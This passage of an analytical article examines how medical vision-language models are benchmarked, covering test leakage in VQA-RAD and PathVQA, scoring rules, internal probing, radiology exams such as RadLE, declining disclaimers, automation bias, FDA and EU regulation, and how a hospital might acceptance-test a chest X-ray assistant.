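Moor and colleagues scored the same models on PathVQA by exact match, text similarity and doctors' ratings of clinical usefulness.

| Model and prompt | Exact match | Text similarity | Doctors' rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVINT, fine-tuned | 0.385 | 0.723 | 1.23 |
| Med-Flamingo, few-shot | 0.303 | 0.678 | 1.81 |
| OpenFlamingo, few-shot | 0.288 | 0.669 | 2.08 |
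| MedVINT, zero-shot | 0.272 | 0.608 | 0.13 |
| Med-Flamingo, zero-shot | 0.120 | 0.521 | 1.72 |
| OpenFlamingo, zero-shot | 0.009 | 0.474 | 2.16 |

Fine-tuned MedVINT led on both automatic measures, but doctors preferred every version of the two Flamingo models to it. OpenFlamingo prompted without examples almost never matched a reference answer, but doctors rated it highest. Moor and colleagues conclude that earlier scoring methods may have overestimated how well models handle pathology.

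The gap between the doctors' ratings and the automatic scores is suspiciously large, though. Zero-shot MedVINT matched the reference answer word for word, and so was correct, on 27% of the questions. If doctors had given each of those answers just one point out of ten and every other answer zero, its average would have been 0.27, twice the actual rating. Doctors may have rated a different mix of questions from the one used for the automatic scores. A screenshot of the rating app shows a set of only 50 problems, while PathVQA's test set has thousands.

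Comparing a model with itself largely avoids this problem. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised OpenFlamingo's exact-match score from 0.009 to 0.288 because the model learned to answer in the dataset's style, but doctors' rating of its answers slipped from 2.16 to 2.08.

### Test material that leaks into training

Lau and colleagues chose VQA-RAD's test questions at random without keeping their images out of the training set. Li and colleagues count 313 of the 315 images in the training set and 203 in the test set, so at least 201 test images also appear in training, with different questions. A model that has learned from a training question that a patient's heart is enlarged can use this to answer a test question about the same X-ray.

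Some versions of the dataset leak even more. Li and colleagues trained on 1,797 questions, but *BPI-MVQA* lists 3,064. The larger set includes questions that the trainees made by fitting existing questions into templates, so a test question may have a near copy in the training set with the same image and answer.

Moor and colleagues called the leakage "severe" and made their own split, in which no image or question appears in both the training and test sets. Fine-tuning MedVINT on this split lowered its exact-match score from 0.167 to 0.133 and its rating from 4.63 to 2.87, whereas LLaVA-Med had gained 23 points on the official split. This doesn't show how much of LLaVA-Med's gain came from leakage, because the models and measures differ, and Moor and colleagues think the small amount of training data may also have contributed to MedVINT's drop.

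*Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also uses a cleaner split, with 103 training images and 99 test images. Two published VQA-RAD scores can therefore come from different test questions.

Test material can also appear in a model's earlier training data. Med-Flamingo was trained on medical textbooks and research figures, and PathVQA's images come from textbooks. Moor and colleagues used an image encoder to find the training images closest to each test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They removed 194 of a reported 6,700 test images, about 3%, because they judged them highly similar to training images. Li and colleagues count only 858 test images but 6,761 test questions, so Moor and colleagues may have counted an image once for every question about it.

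A subtler problem, which Li and colleagues point out, is that nearly every answer in the three test sets also occurs in the training set. Earlier systems that treated the task as classification could therefore answer open questions by choosing from a long list of known answers. Their scores may overstate how well they would handle a question whose answer did not appear in training.

### Answers that a program can't read

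Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 closed questions right and 20 wrong, and refuses to answer the other 30. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy is 50%. If the evaluator drops them, its accuracy is 50 out of 70, or 71%. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how often a user gets a correct answer, while the second measures how often the model is correct when it answers. A model can raise the second figure by refusing hard questions.

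Replies that the scoring program can't interpret can also affect which images an accuracy figure covers. In a mammogram study, Nam and colleagues compared the category a model chose with the category it named in its explanation. Their program could read 66% of Qwen2-VL-7B's explanations for one task and nearly all of MedGemma 4B's. They left out the unreadable ones, so the two models' accuracy figures come from different sets of images.

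The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *OmniMedVQA* scored multiple-choice answers in two ways. One rule takes the option closest to the model's written answer, and the other takes the option the model assigns the highest probability. InstructBLIP identified the type of scan correctly 75% of the time under the first rule and 24% under the second, while RadFM scored 13% and 52%. Over all question types, Med-Flamingo scored 34% and 26%, so it did better than random guessing (27%) only under the first rule. These models are old, but anyone who scores multiple-choice answers still has to choose a rule.

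### Reading the answer from inside the model

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, asked whether a model that gives a wrong answer nevertheless contains the information needed for the right one. They gave each model the image, the question and the answer options, then recorded its internal activations at the last token of the input, before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on these activations:

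$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations from one layer and *p* contains a probability for each option. The probe learns *W* and *b* from up to 1,000 questions with known answers, while the vision-language model stays unchanged. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and chose the best one using a separate set of questions. The table shows average accuracy on closed questions from PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

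| Model | Prompting | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 73.4% | 84.6% |

The larger Gemma model was 12 points ahead of the smaller one with prompting, but less than three points ahead with the probe. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what small models represent internally, and that the main difficulty is getting that information out.

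The probe has an advantage over prompting because it was trained on the dataset. Some of what it learned had nothing to do with the images. When the researchers trained and tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B with black images, it still answered 68.4% of the VQA-RAD questions correctly, compared with 75.3% with real images. Prompting the same model with the real images gave 69.6%. On SLAKE, real images raised the probe's accuracy from 67.7% to 84.1%, which is better evidence that the activations contain visual information.

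Leakage may also affect the VQA-RAD result. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report removing leaked samples, but they kept 263 of the 272 closed test questions in the official split and lost the other nine because of missing images, so most test images probably still appear in the training data.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on the same dataset as the probe before prompting them. The probe still scored higher on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%). Prompting caught up on PathVQA, where the original gap had often exceeded 20 points. Much of that gap therefore seems to reflect training on PathVQA's questions, which would also fit LLaVA-Med's jump from 54% to 91%.

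The probe is less sensitive than prompting to the order of the options. Moving the correct option from first to last lowered InternVL3-1B's accuracy by 10.5 points with prompting and changed it by 2.1 points with the probe. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the order made almost no difference with either method.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. The probe did better on the medical model in eight pairs and on the general one in six. MedGemma 4B was 4.9 points behind Gemma 3 4B, even though its training had included SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and LLaVA-Med was 0.2 points ahead of LLaVA. MediX-R1-2B had the largest gain, 11.3 points. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may explain this gain, but MediX-R1's training data also included all three datasets.

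A probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it when answering. A hospital also cannot probe a closed commercial model, because it has no access to the activations.

### Frontier models and radiologists

Private tests written by experts avoid several of these problems. The best known is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. Its first version had 50 difficult cases to diagnose. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

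Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave the same cases and prompt to Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 51% in the chat interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. Its chat score was three points higher than the trainees' on a 50-point scale. That lead is too small to establish that the model was better, but its improvement over GPT-5 is more convincing.

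A larger version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero. Otherwise it states its confidence and gains points for a correct diagnosis or loses them for a wrong one. Higher confidence increases both the gain and the loss.

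The maximum of 2,000 points implies ten points per case. A model that diagnosed 120 cases correctly and 80 wrongly, always with full confidence, would score 400. A model that got 100 right and 20 wrong with full confidence, and declined the other 80, would score 800 despite diagnosing fewer cases correctly.

Radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, and a newer version has since replaced it. Open models and specialised medical models scored much lower because they attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

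The gap looks different on other tests. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reported in August 2025 that the best model was on par with expert radiologists on a radiology society's quiz cases. Scores on some exams also depend heavily on the text of the questions. On Japan's radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

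*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) came closer to clinical practice by using 32 real patients' cases and comparing the answers with what happened to each patient. Experts graded seven frontier systems and found that the models' main fault was to stop reading an image at the first finding, so a model might report a fracture and miss the tumour beside it. The researchers chose cases with features known to mislead pattern-matching, so the results don't measure how often models fail on ordinary patients. They have kept 28 cases private, which protects the test from leakage but prevents outsiders from checking those cases.

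### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are easiest to justify when researchers use them for controlled comparisons, changing one thing and repeating the same questions. Such experiments can be informative even if the questions are easy. VQA-RAD took only 60 hours of specialists' time, and its questions have since helped show that models can answer without images and change their answers when a question is reworded or a user objects. Repeating RadLE's 50 private cases likewise showed clear progress between two generations of models. Benchmarks also allow frequent testing, whereas doctors could hardly rate thousands of answers every time a developer changed a prompt.

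Absolute scores deserve much less weight. With 272 closed questions, a VQA-RAD score of 61% has a margin of error of about six points, and the true uncertainty is larger because many questions share an image. Scores can be too low if the scoring program cannot read the answer format, or too high if test data leaked into training. Single-image benchmarks also leave out much of a radiologist's work. VQA-RAD shows one slice of a CT scan that may contain hundreds, so the model does not have to find the relevant slice.

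*ABRA* (2026) measures some of that missing work by having models operate a radiology image viewer. When the software supplied the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 on annotating scans and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, Claude's score fell to 0.02 and GPT-5.4's to 0.03. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the ten models, at 0.25. On a second task, assigning a standard category to breast images, Claude's score fell less, from 1.00 to 0.64.

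## What clinical use would require

LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, the two models that set the field's main patterns, are not intended for clinical use. Microsoft treats any deployed use of LLaVA-Med, commercial or not, as out of scope, and calls the model unsuitable for any clinical setting because it was tested on only a narrow set of benchmarks. Moor and colleagues describe Med-Flamingo as a proof of concept that is "not intended nor safe for clinical use".

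Google tells developers that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" and will probably need fine-tuning before it can interpret images, but lets them pursue any use that complies with its terms. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), anyone who distributes a product based on MedGemma must seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. Users alone are responsible for the model's outputs, and they may not use it in any way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google decides that a regulator might do so, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model.

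A hospital that downloads MedGemma and writes its own system prompt takes on much of the work a device manufacturer would normally do. It has to find out how often the assistant is wrong, and it would need a plan in case the model becomes unavailable at short notice.

### Disclaimers in answers about images

A patient who uploads an X-ray to a general chatbot probably hasn't read its terms of use, so a warning in the answer may be the only one they see. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbots' answers included such a warning. They sent 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, three times each, to successive models from four companies, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that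 the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice; a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34.0% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
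| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

Claude's rates fell from 15–24% for 3.5 Sonnet to almost zero for 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell quickly, from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

Sharma and colleagues report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results, because the rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Disclaimers almost vanished from three companies' models, but Gemini kept them and added more to its answers about chest X-rays.

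The more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Newer models tend to be both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so this doesn't mean that a model omits the disclaimer when its answer is more likely to be correct.

Other studies found much higher rates of disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, which used hip X-rays, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The rate also depends on what is counted. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found a disclaimer or advice to see a doctor in 99% of answers to medical questions.

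Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also used a broad definition. In November 2025 they asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about low back pain. Disclaimers or referrals appeared in 82.8% of 250 answers to written questions but in only 28% of 50 answers about images. The 50 answers came from five cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. Some image prompts also asked for a radiology report, which doesn't usually tell its reader to see a doctor.

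Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether patients act on disclaimers. A patient who reads "no pleural effusion" followed by a standard warning may remember only the first part.

### Whether a doctor would catch the mistake

A doctor's check of the output, which developers often cite in response to concerns about errors, works only if the doctor notices when the output is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt to do so.

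In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made both errors more often when they saw wrong AI predictions than when they had no AI. They also had the X-ray and the patient's other data, so access to the evidence did not prevent the additional errors.

The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider other information. A junior doctor on a night shift is an obvious user of these assistants, but the urgency of the work also makes them a risky one. This doctor can look up a drug interaction that a program warns about, but can check an assistant's report of fluid around the left lung only by reading the X-ray, which is the task the doctor wanted help with.

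The patient's history can make an answer look better supported than it is. Zhang and colleagues paired a scan with a contradictory history in two of their cases, and the chatbots tended to describe the scan to fit the history. Two cases are weak evidence, but Restrepo and colleagues found the same in a larger test with chest X-rays. A doctor who types "suspected effusion" may get an answer that repeats the suspicion as a finding, and treat it as a second opinion.

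One possible safeguard is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the assistant's. A hospital could test this by giving doctors a set of X-rays, some paired with deliberately wrong answers from the assistant, and counting how often they change a correct reading. Measuring the model's accuracy alone wouldn't show how often this happens.

### When image-reading software is a medical device

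Under US law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. To qualify, it has to meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, reports and published guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
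- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An assistant that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however cautious its answers are. The FDA illustrates this with two versions of a program that drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis for a professional to review and finalise. If the program works from a radiologist's written findings, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, provided the program meets the other criteria. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it as a device.

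The rule depends on what the software takes as input and what its maker intends it to do with that input. An assistant that received both the X-ray and the radiologist's report would still be a device even if, in practice, it answered entirely from the report.

The FDA defines medical images broadly, so even an everyday photograph of a mole counts as one if software analyses it for a medical purpose. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also meets the definition of a medical device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some such software.

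General chatbots are harder to classify, because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and these chatbots have many uses. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, but according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it does not settle which functions count as devices.

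The FDA states that its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is the best indication of the evidence the agency may ask for. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises it in detail. The FDA proposes to rate each function separately on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rate high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower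 the rating. Functions for patients may rate higher than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error.

Testing would start with benchmarks that measure, among other things, whether answers stay the same when someone repeats or rewords a question, whether the software stays within its intended scope, and whether its confidence is justified. Both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals would count as failures. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real patients' data but the staff treating them don't see its output. Riskier products might need a prospective clinical study.

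The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model on one group of patients. That limitation is real, but monitoring can reveal an error only after a patient has been exposed to it, and only if someone checks the answer against a reliable diagnosis.

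The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its news report *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to take responsibility, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Google's terms for MedGemma put that responsibility on users. A hospital that built its own assistant from an open model would be in an awkward position, as both provider and developer.

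In the EU, software intended for diagnosis is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation, and most of it needs an assessment by an outside body. AI in a device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The device rules already apply, and the postponement doesn't suspend them.

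### Whether a new system prompt makes a new product

A new system prompt can change how many effusions an assistant misses or invents, so an assistant with a changed prompt counts as a different product for testing purposes. The FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes evaluating the finished device as configured for use, not the underlying model alone. HLTH (2026) lists prompts among the components that can change a device's performance when modified, along with the foundation model, retrieval method, guardrails and interface.

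The legal answer is less settled. The FDA asks in its paper which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality system, without returning to the agency. Suppose the system prompt for an authorised device is an instruction to draft a note for a radiologist. Correcting a spelling mistake in it probably would not need a new authorisation. Replacing it with "Explain this X-ray to the patient" probably would, because that changes who uses the device and what for. Many real edits fall between these two cases. For example, adding "Do not report a finding unless you are sure" keeps the intended use the same, but the model may start to miss small effusions.

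Manufacturers can already get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each change, and includes an assessment of the benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer should use the labelling to tell users what has changed. A manufacturer could presumably list permitted prompt edits in such a plan, along with the test each new prompt must pass.

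Changes that the manufacturer didn't make are harder to control. If an assistant runs on another company's online model, that company may update it while the hospital's prompt stays the same. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A downloaded model's parameters stay the same until someone replaces the file, although the software that applies the chat template can still change.

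### An acceptance test for one question

No benchmark can show whether an assistant is good enough for a particular hospital's patients, but the hospital can test this itself for one narrow use. Suppose it wants an assistant to answer "Is there fluid around the lungs?" from adults' chest X-rays, for emergency doctors working at night, until a radiologist reads them in the morning. The test below is a sketch based on the failures researchers have found, not an official standard.

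The hospital first fixes everything that can affect an answer: the exact model version, including any compression, the chat template, the system prompt, the temperature, the token limit, and the way the software resizes the X-ray. It also decides which error rates it will accept before seeing the results, because afterward it would be tempted to choose limits that the assistant had already met.

The hospital then collects X-rays from its own patients, one per patient, including portable and poor-quality films. Public images are a bad substitute because the model may have been trained on them. Two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the assistant's answer. If the patient also had a CT or ultrasound scan, the hospital uses it to settle the diagnosis.

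| What the hospital gives the assistant | What it counts |
|---|---|
| X-rays with fluid | Missed effusions |
| X-rays without fluid | Invented effusions |
| The same X-rays, with the question in several wordings that its doctors use | Changed answers (the flip rate) |
| The question with no image or a blank one | Any answer that reports a finding |
| An X-ray with the opposite finding, and the rest of the prompt unchanged | Answers that fail to change |
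| A colleague's wrong opinion, then a correct one | Correct answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected |
| X-rays too poor to read | Definite answers |

The rates of missed and falsely reported effusions need separate limits because the two errors harm different patients. If only 5% of patients had an effusion, an assistant that missed every one could still be 95% accurate.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the software withholds an answer (abstention) and what happens next. Suppose 300 patients have fluid, and the assistant reports it in 240, denies it in 15 and gives no answer in 45. If a radiologist is called for all 45, the assistant causes 15 misses, or 5%. If busy doctors read a missing answer as "no fluid", there are up to 60 misses, or 20%. The software should therefore display something like "Not assessed: call the radiologist on duty", and the hospital should check that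 doctors do so.

An assistant that passes could next run in shadow mode for some weeks, which would reveal failed uploads, images matched to the wrong patient and other faults that don't appear in a prepared set of images. The hospital would then need to test it with doctors to find out whether it improves their decisions.

### How many X-rays are enough

Suppose the assistant reads X-rays from 300 patients with fluid and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

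$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So a perfect result in 300 cases still allows a true miss rate of up to about 1%. When no case is missed, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. The hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a miss for a limit of 0.1%, and 60 for a limit of 5%. A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

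The 300 cases must all be patients with fluid, because an effusion can be missed only in a patient who has one. If one X-ray in ten shows fluid, the hospital has to go through about 3,000 to find that many. It can shorten the search by looking through old reports for effusions, but radiologists tend to mention obvious effusions more reliably than slight ones, so the test set might be too easy.

The cases also have to be independent. Asking five versions of the question about 60 X-rays produces 300 answers but only 60 cases, because the five answers about the same X-ray are likely to be right or wrong together. The result applies only to patients like those in the test. A hospital that tested an assistant only on adults would have to test it again before using it in a new children's ward.

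The hospital would have to repeat the test after any change to the model, the template or the system prompt, and after replacing an X-ray machine. A fixed set of X-rays makes this easy, since the software can run through all of them overnight. But if staff keep adjusting the prompt until it passes on the same images, the prompt will end up tailored to those images. Keeping a second set aside and using it rarely guards against this.

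### Where specialists are scarce

A large hospital in a rich country would compare an assistant with its radiologists. In a rural clinic with an X-ray machine but no radiologist, the alternative may be that nobody trained reads the film. An assistant could still be useful there even if it would be a poor replacement for a specialist.

Some developers are already building clinical tools with Google's models. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* lists an eye care project in India that uses MedGemma, an offline version of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda, and a cervical cancer screening project in Zambia that uses MedSigLIP, a related image encoder. These projects are evidence of demand, but not yet of better outcomes for patients.

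Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray at the clinic and 50 of them have fluid around the lungs. An assistant with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would detect 40 of the 50 and raise 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of the 135 patients flagged would have fluid, so the assistant's answer would not be enough to justify putting a needle in a patient's chest. But a health worker with a portable ultrasound device could examine 135 people much more easily than 1,000. These figures are hypothetical, and the clinic would have to measure its own.

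The main danger is to the ten patients with undetected fluid, because a false "no" might lead a nurse to send home someone they would otherwise have referred. The clinic can limit this harm by using the assistant's answer only to add care. A "yes" leads to an ultrasound scan. After a "no", the nurse treats the patient as if nobody had read the X-ray. If staff follow this rule, a missed effusion leaves the patient no worse off than they would have been without the assistant. Automation bias makes the rule hard to follow, so the clinic might do better to have the software display only positive results.

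The 95 patients falsely flagged as having fluid still take up ultrasound time that others may need, and some may travel a long way for a follow-up. If the clinic could not check positive answers, the case for using the assistant would be much weaker.

A clinic without a radiologist could have one elsewhere read the X-rays for its acceptance test. The radiologist would read several hundred films once, and clinics in the same region with similar patients and equipment could share the films and readings. An offline model suits this arrangement because the version that passed the test stays in use until someone replaces it.
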